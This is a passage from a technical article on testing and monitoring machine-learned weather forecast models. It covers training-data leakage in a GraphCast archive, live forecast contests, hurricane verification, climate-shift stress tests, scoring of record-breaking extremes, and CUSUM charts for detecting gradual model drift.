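Years can differ in difficulty far more than they do in the invented grid. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) measures difficulty by the errors of simple statistical models that use only a storm's recent behaviour and how past storms behaved. In 2025 the average error of the NHC's own five-day forecasts of wind speed in the Atlantic was 20.4 knots, 50 per cent above the average of the previous five years. The statistical model's error was 90 per cent above its own average for those years. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that the storms were much harder to predict than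 usual. The forecasters had improved relative to the statistical model.

### A leak in a public dataset

Caravan MultiMet is a dataset for researchers who build flood and river-flow models. Shalev and Kratzert, both at Google Research, combined rainfall estimates and weather forecasts for the areas that drain to 22,492 river gauges in 48 countries. The dataset includes GraphCast forecasts for 2016 to 2023. An earlier version of the paper stated that each year's forecasts came from a GraphCast model trained only on data up to that year. If so, all eight years would have been fair tests.

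In a correction dated November 2026, Shalev and Kratzert explain that only two versions of GraphCast produced the whole archive. The version fine-tuned on 2016 to 2021 made the forecasts for 2016 to 2022, and the version fine-tuned on 2016 to 2022 made those for 2023. The model had therefore already trained on 2016 to 2021 when it forecast those years, and had trained on 2016 and 2017 twice, so only 2022 and 2023 are true test years.

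Leakage of this kind can make a model seem to get worse with age. Forecasts for years in the training data are likely to be unrealistically accurate, so a researcher who plots GraphCast's error by year from this archive may see it rise in 2022 and attribute the rise to the changing climate or the age of the model.

Shalev and Kratzert's quality checks could not have exposed the mistake. They compared each product with ERA5-Land, a land-surface dataset derived from ERA5, and leakage makes forecasts agree better with it. The correction also reports a processing bug that gave each river basin the GraphCast values from 0.25 degrees further east, up to 28 km away. This bug probably made the forecasts look worse, so the two mistakes may have partly cancelled out.

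Shalev and Kratzert still allow the years 2016 to 2021 as input for training flood models. This is also risky because a flood model that learns from unrealistically good rain forecasts may rely too heavily on rain forecasts later. The obvious safeguard is to store each archived forecast with the last training date of the model that made it, so that a scoring program can reject forecasts for earlier dates.

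### When a whole field uses the same test years

Even a clean test year becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between designs, because the best design's score is partly luck. Suppose 20 designs are equally good, and each one's score on a test year differs from its true average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 K. The best of the 20 will on average look about 0.019 K better than it is, which is as much as a year of ageing in the invented grid.

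The usual defence is to choose among designs using a separate set of years, called validation data, and to run the final test only once. A team that follows this rule can still be influenced by the test years through other teams' designs. GraphCast's headline results, for example, are for 2018. A later team that copies part of GraphCast's design because it did well has indirectly selected on the weather of 2018, even if it has never run a forecast for that year.

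It is hard to know how much this inflates published scores. Weather researchers can check more easily than researchers in most fields, because each January they have a full new year of data that no one has used, and they can rerun old models on it. Comparing the models' ranking on the old test year with their ranking on the new one would give a rough measure of the inflation.

### Forecasts filed before the outcome exists

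The strictest holdout is weather that has not happened yet. If a team submits a forecast before the weather occurs, a mislabelled archive or repeated testing cannot reveal the outcome.

ECMWF has run a competition on this principle, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. Teams submit forecasts every week for the periods 19 to 25 and 26 to 32 days ahead, and ECMWF scores them once the weather has occurred. For each place, a forecast gives the probability that temperature, air pressure or rainfall will be in each of five ranges that are equally likely in the historical record. Scores measure skill relative to climatology, so a forecast that assigns 20 per cent to every range gets zero.

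*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first six months, from September 2025 to February 2026. Only five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first three months, and seven did in the next three. MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft, ranked first throughout. It uses machine learning to correct IFS forecasts, and it was significantly better than the IFS for every variable and lead time. The best model that used no physics-based forecast, a version of AIFS, showed little significant improvement over the IFS except for rainfall. Learned models have done better at shorter lead times, though forecasting three and four weeks ahead is difficult for any system.

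Talib and colleagues took the rising scores as a sign that teams were improving their systems. In August 2026 a member of the contest's advisory board questioned how much of the progress came from new participants. ECMWF then separately counted the models that had taken part in at least 80 per cent of the weeks. The number of these established models that beat climatology had stayed fairly stable, and most of the increase came from new models, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026). Skill was also unusually high during the current El Niño and recent heatwaves. Filing forecasts in advance prevents leakage, but it does not separate a model's quality from the difficulty of the season. Because teams may keep changing their models, the contest also provides little evidence of how a frozen model's skill changes over time.

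Live contests expose practical problems that tests on archived data don't. The MicroEnsemble team had to produce its forecasts at weekends because ECMWF's forecasts reached it late. Other participants had trouble getting data on time or automating their submissions.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) has been scoring forecasts made in advance for longer. It issues a forecast for each storm every six hours and, after the season, compares the predicted positions and wind speeds with a reconstruction of each storm called the best track. It scores computer models the same way, counting only output that forecasters could have had in time. If a model finishes too late, the NHC uses the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

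The NHC first used learned models in its daily work in the 2025 season. Cangialosi and colleagues use the same cases to compare the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble with the NHC's official forecasts and with other models. The table gives the average error in the predicted position, converted from nautical miles to kilometres.

| Region and lead time | NHC official | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physics-based | Forecasts |
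|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 | 49 | 70 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 | 123 | 190 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 | 321 | 323 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 | 51 | 65 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 | 84 | 131 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 | 162 | 252 | 49 |

DeepMind's model was 18 per cent more accurate than the official forecast at three days in the Atlantic and 22 per cent more accurate at five days in the eastern Pacific. For wind speed, it was about level with the NHC in the Atlantic and mostly worse in the eastern Pacific. The samples are smaller than they look because each storm gets a new forecast every six hours. The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic come from a handful of storms, so one badly predicted storm can move the average a lot. DeepMind's forecasts were also missing early in the season, and the comparison leaves out the first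 two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

The official forecast is not independent of DeepMind's model either, because the NHC's forecasters could see the model's output for most of the season. In 2026 the NHC added the model to some of the model blends it uses as guidance, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The more the NHC relies on the model, the smaller the gap between the official forecast and the model's should become, whether or not the model changes.

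Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in the 2025 season ECMWF's AIFS predicted the paths of storms better than the physics-based IFS but had practically no skill at predicting their strength. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third in tests on the 2025 season. That result needs confirmation from another season, because 2025 is the season that exposed the fault. The unofficial 2026 figures in Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) can't be used for this because they leave out both the IFS and AIFS.

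Those figures, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, run to 6 September 2026 and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model again had the smallest position errors, up to 30 per cent below the NHC's at five days, and its wind speed errors were about the same as the NHC's. So it has kept its lead in a second season with very different weather.

Hurricane Isaias provided a prominent test in October. From its first advisory, the NHC closely followed DeepMind's model, which predicted a stronger storm on a different path from most physics-based models. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* described this choice while the storm was still at sea, before anyone knew whether it was the right one. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane. Conventional models had initially pointed towards southeastern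 Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). A live test can only cover the weather that occurs, and Isaias was just one storm, the first Atlantic hurricane of an unusually quiet season.

### What a holdout costs

The most recent years make the best test, but they are also the most valuable for training, because they are closest to the present climate and their data come from the current satellites and the most recent analysis software. Setting aside two years would remove about 4 per cent of the 46-year archive (1979 to 2024) from the main training, but 29 per cent of the data for fine-tuning, for which AIFS ENS 2 used only seven years. The most important analyses, from the new version of the IFS that was not yet in operation, were scarcer still. ECMWF fine-tuned the model on these too, and each month held back for testing would have left one month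 less for adapting the model to its new input.

A developer can get around this by testing a version with an early cutoff and then retraining the same design on all the data before release. The released model is then probably better than the tested one, but nobody has tested it on weather it has not trained on. Only live forecasts can provide that test, and a model may be replaced before it has a full year of live scores. ECMWF replaced AIFS ENS 1 after little more than ten months in operation.

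## Testing on conditions the archive does not contain

A holdout of recent years tests a model on weather similar to its training data, so it shows little about how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in the archive, or a climate warmer than any since 1979. To find out, researchers have removed a class of events from the training data, started forecasts in a colder or warmer climate, and used the difference between winter and summer as a stand-in for climate change.

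### Removing the strongest storms from training

Nobody can score a forecast of an unprecedented storm until one occurs. A developer can simulate this situation by removing all strong storms from the training data and then testing the model on real strong storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with hurricanes and typhoons, which meteorologists rank by wind speed from Category 1 to Category 5.

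Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model with public code, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. For one training set they removed every global weather state in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics dropped below 988 hPa, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This removed a quarter of the data, which could by itself make a model worse, so they made a control set by removing the same amount at random from states without major cyclones. Two more sets each left out strong storms in one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the complete archive.

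The test covered 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, defined here as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. The models trained on the complete archive and the control models both forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though usually too weakly. The models trained without strong storms followed the intensification for about a day, until the pressure came near 988 hPa. After that, their forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm that had already passed the threshold, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day, their forecast pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, while almost all of the other two groups' forecasts fell below 970 hPa.

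Neither the output nor the usual scores showed that these forecasts were wrong. The three groups had similar RMSE for global and tropical weather and did about equally well on cyclone tracks and on weaker storms, so a service that relied on a standard holdout would have approved all three.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many mid-latitude winter storms with pressures below 988 hPa. These did not help, probably because winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts and tropical cyclones from the heat of condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast intensification there, and for 3 of the 13 test storms they did about as well as models trained on the complete archive.

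The same group has since reported a similar transfer for rain. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published comparisons, cites the group's study of the 2024 Dubai rainfall. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the heaviest in the region's training data. A global model's training data can still include similar events from other regions.

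The experiment covers only 20 storms and one older model, FourCastNet. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because training it takes little compute. They expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test any. The strongest storms left in the training data were about Category 2, so the models had to extrapolate by several categories. A warming climate will probably require a smaller jump, because a real record storm would more likely be a little stronger than the strongest ones in the archive.

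Developers often propose adding physical constraints to training as a remedy. Sun and colleagues checked whether forecasts satisfied one such constraint, the balance between pressure and wind around a cyclone's centre. Even the models trained on the complete archive violated it within about 200 km of the centre, yet they forecast the storms much better than the models trained on the incomplete archive. The missing examples are therefore a more likely cause of the failure than the missing physics. Sun and colleagues think it is more promising to simulate rare strong storms with a physics-based model and add them to the training data, though they did not try this.

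### Starting forecasts in 1955 and 2049

In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested AI models, without retraining them, in climates the models had not been trained on. They ran ten-day forecasts with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS, starting from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049.

1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023. The 1955 forecasts started from an extension of ERA5 back in time, and the 2023 forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses. For 2049, Rackow and colleagues used a climate simulation in which a version of the IFS, coupled to an ocean model, ran on its own from 2020 onward. In that simulation, 2049 is about 1.5 K warmer than 2023 and 2.9 K warmer than the pre-industrial climate.

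The RMSE of temperature near the ground grew with lead time at similar rates in 2023 and 2049. The error was somewhat larger in 1955, but the forecasts were still skilful. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes driving the weather over a few days do not change fundamentally as the climate warms. The results for bias were less reassuring, and the table gives the approximate change in average global temperature error over ten days, in K.

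| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, early version | +0.3 | near 0 | −0.4 |
| GraphCast | +0.3 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

AIFS warmed the cold year and cooled the warm one, so in both cases it drifted towards the climate of its training data. In 2049 it cooled by 0.04 K a day. Pangu-Weather cools by about 0.03 K a day even in the present climate and cooled by 0.07 K a day in 2049, so its extra cooling matches that of AIFS.

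In the warmer climate, GraphCast makes two errors that cancel, so it appears unaffected. Its forecasts cooled over land, in much the same places as the other models' forecasts, and warmed over the tropical oceans. The cooling over land was generally strongest where the simulated climate of 2049 differed most from that of 2023. All three models' forecasts also cooled sharply over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica. The simulation had lost much of the sea ice there, and none of the models receives sea ice as an input, so their forecasts drifted towards the temperatures normal for an ice-covered sea.

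A drift of this size barely changes the RMSE, so a stress test that reported only the RMSE would have shown no problem with AIFS.

### Why a simulated truth is weaker than a real one

Forecasts for 2023 can be checked against measurements, but forecasts for 2049 can be checked only against the IFS simulation. If the IFS handles clouds badly in a warmer climate, a learned model will score better by reproducing the mistake than by getting the clouds right. AIFS and GraphCast probably had an advantage because their developers had fine-tuned both on IFS data. During the first two days of the forecast, AIFS had a lower RMSE in 2049 than in 2023, and Rackow and colleagues suspect that it was partly emulating the IFS.

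A simulated atmosphere is also easier to predict. New observations keep correcting an analysis of real weather, and no forecast can anticipate those corrections, which a simulation does not have. The good RMSE for 2049 therefore likely overstates how well the models would do on real weather.

The cold drift is stronger evidence. Rackow and colleagues repeated the test for several years, including 2020, 2025 and 2049, using the simulation for both the starting states and the truth against which they compared the forecasts. The strong cold bias appeared only in 2049, so the switch from real to simulated data cannot explain it. Researchers have also found a cold bias in learned models' forecasts of the real weather of 2020 to 2025.

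Testing on 1955 avoids relying on a simulated truth, but fewer observations are available for that year, about 5,000 a day over land, against 10,000 to 20,000 in the period from 1979 to 2020. Where observations are missing, the reanalysis consists mostly of a short IFS forecast. The test also covers a cooler climate, while forecasters need to know how the models perform in a warmer one.

Other learned models did much worse in a similar test. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) examines the 2017 storm at California's Oroville Dam. It uses runs of a physics-based model as the truth for a warmer and a colder climate. Two learned models, AFNO and SFNO, lost almost all of the effect of the warmer climate within 24 hours.

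### GenCast and NeuralGCM in the same three years

In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) tested four models on the same three years, using the same simulation for 2049. The models were GraphCast, AIFS, Google DeepMind's ensemble model GenCast, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air motion and adds learned components.

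Near the ground, each model's RMSE again grew at a similar rate in all three climates, but the biases for 2049 differed. GraphCast cooled, mostly over the Northern Hemisphere and most strongly from June to August. GenCast developed a warm bias over the southern oceans and had almost no skill left by day ten. NeuralGCM drifted least. The conference poster by Amiramjadi and colleagues reports that the other three models lost nearly all their predictive power above about 200 hPa (some 12 km up) in both the colder and the warmer climate, which checking only the temperature near the ground would not have revealed.

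GraphCast's average temperature stayed level in the 2024 experiment but fell in this one. Rackow and colleagues ran the operational version, fine-tuned on ECMWF data, while Amiramjadi and colleagues ran a coarser version trained only on ERA5 up to 2017. A stress test result therefore applies to a particular version of a model, and a service would have to repeat the test after each retraining.

The poster attributes NeuralGCM's stability mainly to its physical equations. That may be right, but NeuralGCM also has 37 height levels where the other three models have 13, and it receives some conditions from outside during the run. Comparing four finished models cannot separate these possible causes. A developer would have to build versions that differ in only one of them.

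### Using the seasons as a stand-in for climate change

The archive already contains large shifts in climate, because places go from winter to summer each year. Typical temperature and humidity change between the seasons, while the laws of physics stay the same. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, asked whether a model that copes well with a change of season also copes well with a change of climate.

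The study used up to 200 small neural networks with different designs and training settings. Each network estimated a month's rainfall at a grid point from the air temperature near the ground, the 500 hPa height and the amount of water vapour above that point. In the seasonal test, the networks trained on the cooler season of every year and then estimated rainfall for the warmer one. In the climate test, networks with the same designs trained on data from 1979 to 1988 and estimated rainfall for 2019 to 2025.

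Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then compared the errors across designs, separately for the tropics and the middle latitudes of each hemisphere. In three of these four regions, designs with smaller errors in the seasonal test also had smaller errors in the climate test. The relation does not hold where the climate shift is too weak to separate good designs from bad ones. A developer can check for this by comparing each network's error on the later years with its error on its training data. If the ratio is nearly the same for all designs, the climate test can't rank them.

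A model may do worse in summer because summer rain is harder to predict, whatever the model trained on. To allow for this, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used a ratio in a second experiment:

relative error = error of the winter-trained model on summer data / error of the summer-trained model on summer data

If the winter-trained model has an error of 1.2 and the summer-trained one an error of 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, meaning the shift has raised the error by 20 per cent. This measure was used to test 336 networks, of seven designs, that stand in for clouds and other small-scale processes inside a climate model. The ratio was generally higher the more the training and test seasons differed. For calculating radiation at the ground, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers was the most robust to a change of season but the least accurate within its own season.

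The seasonal test is easy to run and scores models against real weather. Its evidence so far comes from networks that estimate rainfall for the same month as their input, which is much easier than forecasting the global atmosphere ten days ahead. That evidence covers how designs rank against each other, but not how much accuracy a given model will lose. The paper is also inconsistent about which season is used for training, since a table in its appendix lists the warm or wet season for three of the four regions. To apply the test to a global model such as AIFS, a developer would have to remove the warm season separately in each hemisphere, because global data from December to February includes the Southern Hemisphere's summer.

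### Why daily verification says little about the rarest events

A weather service needs stress tests even though it checks its forecasts every day, because even a long run of daily checks contains few rare events. If a town has a 39-year temperature archive and a stable climate, next year has a 1 in 40 chance of breaking the record high, since each of the 40 years is equally likely to hold it. The service would check 365 daily forecasts for the town that year and probably find no record among them. Hot records now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate, but even at four times the rate, the town would wait about ten years for the next one, longer than any learned model has been in operation.

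Pooling locations worldwide gives far more cases. Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 cases of record heat over land in ERA5 in 2020, 53,345 of record wind and 32,991 of record cold. These cases are not independent, because a single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring grid cells and on several days. For the strongest cyclones, even the global sample is tiny, with about five to seven Category 5 storms a year. If a model forecast 20 such storms in a row correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, since a model with that failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 20 right (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

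Averages can also hide failures on rare events. If one forecast in 1,000 concerns an extreme event, and the model's typical error doubles in those cases, the average squared error rises by only 0.3 per cent and the RMSE by 0.15 per cent. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports, for example, that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks in the north-west Pacific from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

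### Scoring the extremes that did occur

Scoring only the days on which an extreme occurred penalizes good forecasts. Suppose the best possible forecast for certain days is an average of 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. Temperatures break the record on about 7 per cent of such days and average 41.9 °C when they do. A perfect forecast of the average therefore looks 3.9 °C too cold on record days. A forecast of 42 °C every time would look excellent on record days but be 4 °C too warm on average.

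Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and it matters for the best-known result about learned models and record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES. The learned models mostly did better over all cases, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors were also larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a limited ability to extrapolate.

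Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, show that errors would grow with the margin by which a record is broken even in an ideal forecast of the average, so this pattern alone is no evidence of poor extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues found that on record cases HRES was warmer than the average of the IFS ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time, and its RMSE was much lower. Both forecasts come from the same physics-based system, so HRES cannot owe its advantage to better extrapolation. It has the advantage because selecting record days favours any single run over an average.

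A fairer method scores every day but counts only what happens beyond the record. For a record u, each forecast value and each outcome x is replaced by

v(x) = max(x, u)

and the CRPS then works as usual. If the record is 40 °C and the temperature reaches only 38 °C, an ensemble that gave a high probability of 41 °C still loses points. The score therefore penalizes both missed records and false alarms.

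Learned ensembles do well when scored this way. Wessel and colleagues also counted the record heat cases in 2022 that were hotter than any member of an ensemble had forecast. The IFS ensemble missed 39 to 45 per cent of the records in this way, depending on the lead time, and WeatherNext 2 missed 9 to 17 per cent. Statistical correction reduced the IFS ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 per cent, so many of them came from the ensemble being too narrow and too cold, which forecasters can largely correct after the run.

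Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on weather in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. They also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps scaled to the year-to-year variation in monthly extremes at each place. As the threshold rose, the learned models' advantage grew for heat, but for wind it shrank, especially at longer lead times.

The two studies reached different results for the IFS ensemble. Wessel and colleagues compared it with HRES data and found that record heat occurred 48 per cent more often than its probabilities implied. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared it with ERA5 and found that it too often forecast records far beyond the old ones. The choice of reference data may explain part of the difference, since Wessel and colleagues counted more heat records in the HRES data than in ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues also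 re-examined single forecasts for 2020, one of the years that Zhang and colleagues had studied, and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models.

### What the published comparisons show

Messori and colleagues surveyed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. For extremes similar to those in the training data, they find that learned models are mostly better at forecasting temperature and cyclone tracks. Physics-based models are often better at forecasting cyclone intensity and the strongest winds in storms. The evidence on heavy rain is mixed. Combining the two kinds of model, for instance by using a learned model to correct a physics-based forecast, gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements.

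In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and brought a temperature drop of more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. Researchers who studied the case suspect that these models had learned the typical speed of such fronts, which happened to be closer to this front's actual speed than the physics-based forecasts were.

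Only a handful of the 73 papers in the review by Messori and colleagues deal with record-breaking events, and the review concludes that physics-based models do better on these. That conclusion rests almost entirely on learned models that give a single forecast and were trained on squared error. The review left out preprints, so it does not cover the two studies of learned ensembles. Its warning still applies to single-output models such as AIFS Single, because a smoothed forecast understates the peak of an extreme whether or not the model can extrapolate.

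The success on record heat is consistent with the failure on withheld cyclones, because a temperature that breaks the record in London is common in Madrid, and a global model trains on data from both. The models trained without strong cyclones had no comparable storm anywhere in their data. Wessel and colleagues also defined the 2022 records relative to 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, which may already have included similar heat in the same places.

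### What a service can learn before release

The tests differ greatly in how much computing time they need. Starting a finished model in a warmer climate requires no training. Each forecast for 2049 took less than two minutes, so a year of daily forecasts would take about 12 hours. A weather service can run this test on every new version. Withholding experiments require training new models. Each of the 25 copies of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four graphics processors. GraphCast took four weeks on 32 processors, so training 25 copies one after another on the same machine would take almost two years. Developers will therefore mostly run withholding experiments on small models and have to assume that the results carry over to larger ones.

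The 2049 experiment also tests more warming than an operational model will face. The simulated world warms by about 0.06 K a year between 2023 and 2049, so after two years in use, a model would be forecasting in a climate about 0.12 K warmer than at its release. If the drift grows in proportion to the warming, the early AIFS would then be about 0.03 K too cold after ten days, averaged over the globe. This drift is negligible for a model that ECMWF replaces every year or two, but would matter for one run unchanged for decades. The experiment is more useful as a guide to monitoring. It suggests measuring the bias over land and over the oceans separately, and at long lead times, where the drift has had time to build up.

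Failing a stress test is stronger evidence than passing one. The test with withheld cyclones showed that one model could not forecast a kind of storm missing from its training data. A pass applies only to the conditions, model version and reference data that the developers chose, which is why Sun and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate.

Before release, a service can also search its training data for events like those that matter most to its users, wherever in the world they happened. The model has a reasonable chance of forecasting an event well if the data contains similar ones, as with heat that is normal further south. If the search finds none, forecasters have good reason to keep a physics-based forecast beside the learned one, because the learned model's output may look entirely normal when it is wrong.

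## Telling slow degradation from a hard year

A learned model's errors in daily use rise and fall with the weather. One stormy winter can raise them more than several years of slow degradation would. Factories have long used statistical methods to find small, lasting changes in noisy measurements, and weather services can apply the same methods to forecast errors.

### Monitoring a frozen model

The service first chooses a baseline period in which it assumes the model works as intended. This period should cover at least a full year, because bias changes with the seasons, and it has to come after the last training date, because leakage would make any later year look like a decline. The service can avoid waiting a year for its baseline by rerunning the frozen model on a year between the end of the training data and the release. The analyses for that year should come from the same software version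 as the live ones.

Next, the service pairs each day's error with that of a reference forecast for the same day and keeps only the difference. If a and b are the two errors,

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 · Cov(a, b)

When the weather makes both forecasts bad on the same days, the covariance of their errors is large, and the difference between the errors varies much less than either error does. Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 K and a correlation of 0.875. The variance of the difference is then 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.63 = 0.09, and its standard deviation is 0.3 K. Halving the standard deviation means that detecting a given change takes a quarter as many days. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (2023) reports an extreme case, in which a learned model that adds fine detail to coarse weather maps beat a simpler statistical method at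 all 205 times tested, although the scores varied from one time to the next.

For monitoring, the reference should be a fixed system such as the ERA5 forecasts, so that an upgrade to the reference is not mistaken for ageing in the AI model. The two systems may also start their forecasts at different hours. GenCast's forecasts started six hours apart from ECMWF's, so its evaluation sometimes used the average of two ECMWF forecasts, one started six hours earlier and one six hours later.

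Errors also persist from day to day, so the service has to work out how many independent days its record is worth. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses a common correction:

N_eff = N · (1 − r) / (1 + r)

N is the number of days, r is the correlation between the paired difference on one day and on the next, and N_eff is the number of independent days that would carry the same information. When r = 0.5, N_eff is one third of N.

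The correction can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 730 forecasts from 2018, which were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the variable and the lead time. The smallest numbers mostly occurred at short lead times and high in the atmosphere. In *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), 244 forecasts were equivalent to 90 to 215 independent ones. In July, GraphCast's average error for the 500 hPa height was 26 m²/s² (about 2.7 metres) larger than that of the IFS, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

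These corrections account for correlation over days and weeks, but not for differences between years. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) compares forecasts for several weeks ahead on 102 weekly starting dates. It tests significance with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random blocks of consecutive dates from the test period and measures how much the average score changes between draws. Blocks of eight weeks preserve the correlation within a season, but the paper still calls its uncertainty ranges optimistic, because two test years contain little information about how much one year differs from another. The tests in *GenCast* (2023) also assume a climate that does not change. This assumption does little harm when comparing two models on the weather of 2019, but it is not valid when looking for the effect of warming on a model.

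The service then keeps a running total of departures from the baseline. The usual method is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. If x is the paired difference on day i and μ₀ its baseline average, the chart tracks two totals:

S⁺(i) = max(0, S⁺(i−1) + x(i) − μ₀ − k)  
S⁻(i) = max(0, S⁻(i−1) − x(i) + μ₀ − k)

S⁺ grows when the forecasts become warmer than in the baseline period, and S⁻ grows when they become colder. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps random departures from building up. Neither total can fall below zero, so a run of good days cannot offset a later decline. The service raises an alarm when either total passes a level h. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), k is often half a standard deviation of x, and h is commonly four standard deviations.

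A chart of this kind has worked on a similar problem in astronomy. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) applies CUSUM charts to the observatories that count sunspots, whose counts can drift gradually or change with the observer on duty. The researchers measured each station's departures against a baseline average and standard deviation that vary over time. They also capped each running total at twice the alarm level, because a very large total stayed above the alarm level long after the fault had ended. A weather service would need the same cap after, say, a month of faulty soil moisture in its analyses.

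A global average can hide a change that affects one region or one kind of weather, so the service should keep separate totals for regions, seasons, and hot and cold extremes. It should pick hot days by forecast temperature, because even a good forecast looks too cold on the days that turned out hottest.

A regional departure can also come from errors in the data used as the truth. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports that GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for 06 UTC were slightly too cold over land on average but 0.14 K too warm in part of Ethiopia. ERA5's temperatures there are sometimes wrong, and GraphCast may have learned to hedge against the errors. The researchers compared this warm bias with the biases in about 186,000 randomly placed land areas of the same size and found it was 2.46 standard deviations from their average. About 1.4 per cent of normally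 distributed values lie at least that far from the mean, so a service that watched several hundred regions would find a few such departures by chance.

For the same reason, the service should set its alarm levels before it sees the data and adjust them for the number of totals it keeps. Someone who sets them afterwards can nearly always find a region and a starting date that make the model look worse.

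### How long a small shift takes to detect

Suppose the paired daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 K, and the model suddenly becomes 0.1 K colder. For a single test at the end of a fixed period, the number of independent days needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.3 / 0.1)² ≈ 71

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.5, the test needs three times as many days, about 212, or seven months. Without a reference forecast, it would need more than two years, assuming a standard deviation of 0.6 K and the same correlation. These figures assume that the baseline average is known exactly, but with the same correlation a one-year baseline leaves it uncertain by about 0.03 K.

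The number of days needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Judging by the stress test on simulated weather for 2049, an early AIFS might be about 0.03 K too cold after two years in use. Detecting a shift that small would take about 2,350 days, or almost six and a half years. Daily verification can detect an abrupt fault, such as a change in the starting analyses, but it can hardly detect the effect of warming on a model that a service replaces every year or two.

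The calculation assumes the service runs the test only once. A service that repeats a 5 per cent test every week will eventually get a false alarm, so CUSUM users choose k and h by the average wait for an alarm. The table gives approximate waits, in independent days, for the same 0.3 K standard deviation.

| Allowance k | Alarm level h | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait for an alarm after a 0.1 K shift |
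|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 K | 1.2 K | 170 | 51 |
| 0.05 K | 4.2 K | 1,360 | 73 |
| 0.05 K | 6.3 K | 14,500 | 115 |

The first row shows the common setting, which suits shifts of a full standard deviation. For smaller shifts, k should be about half the shift that the service wants to detect. Raising the alarm level by half, as in the last row, makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays detection by only 42 days.

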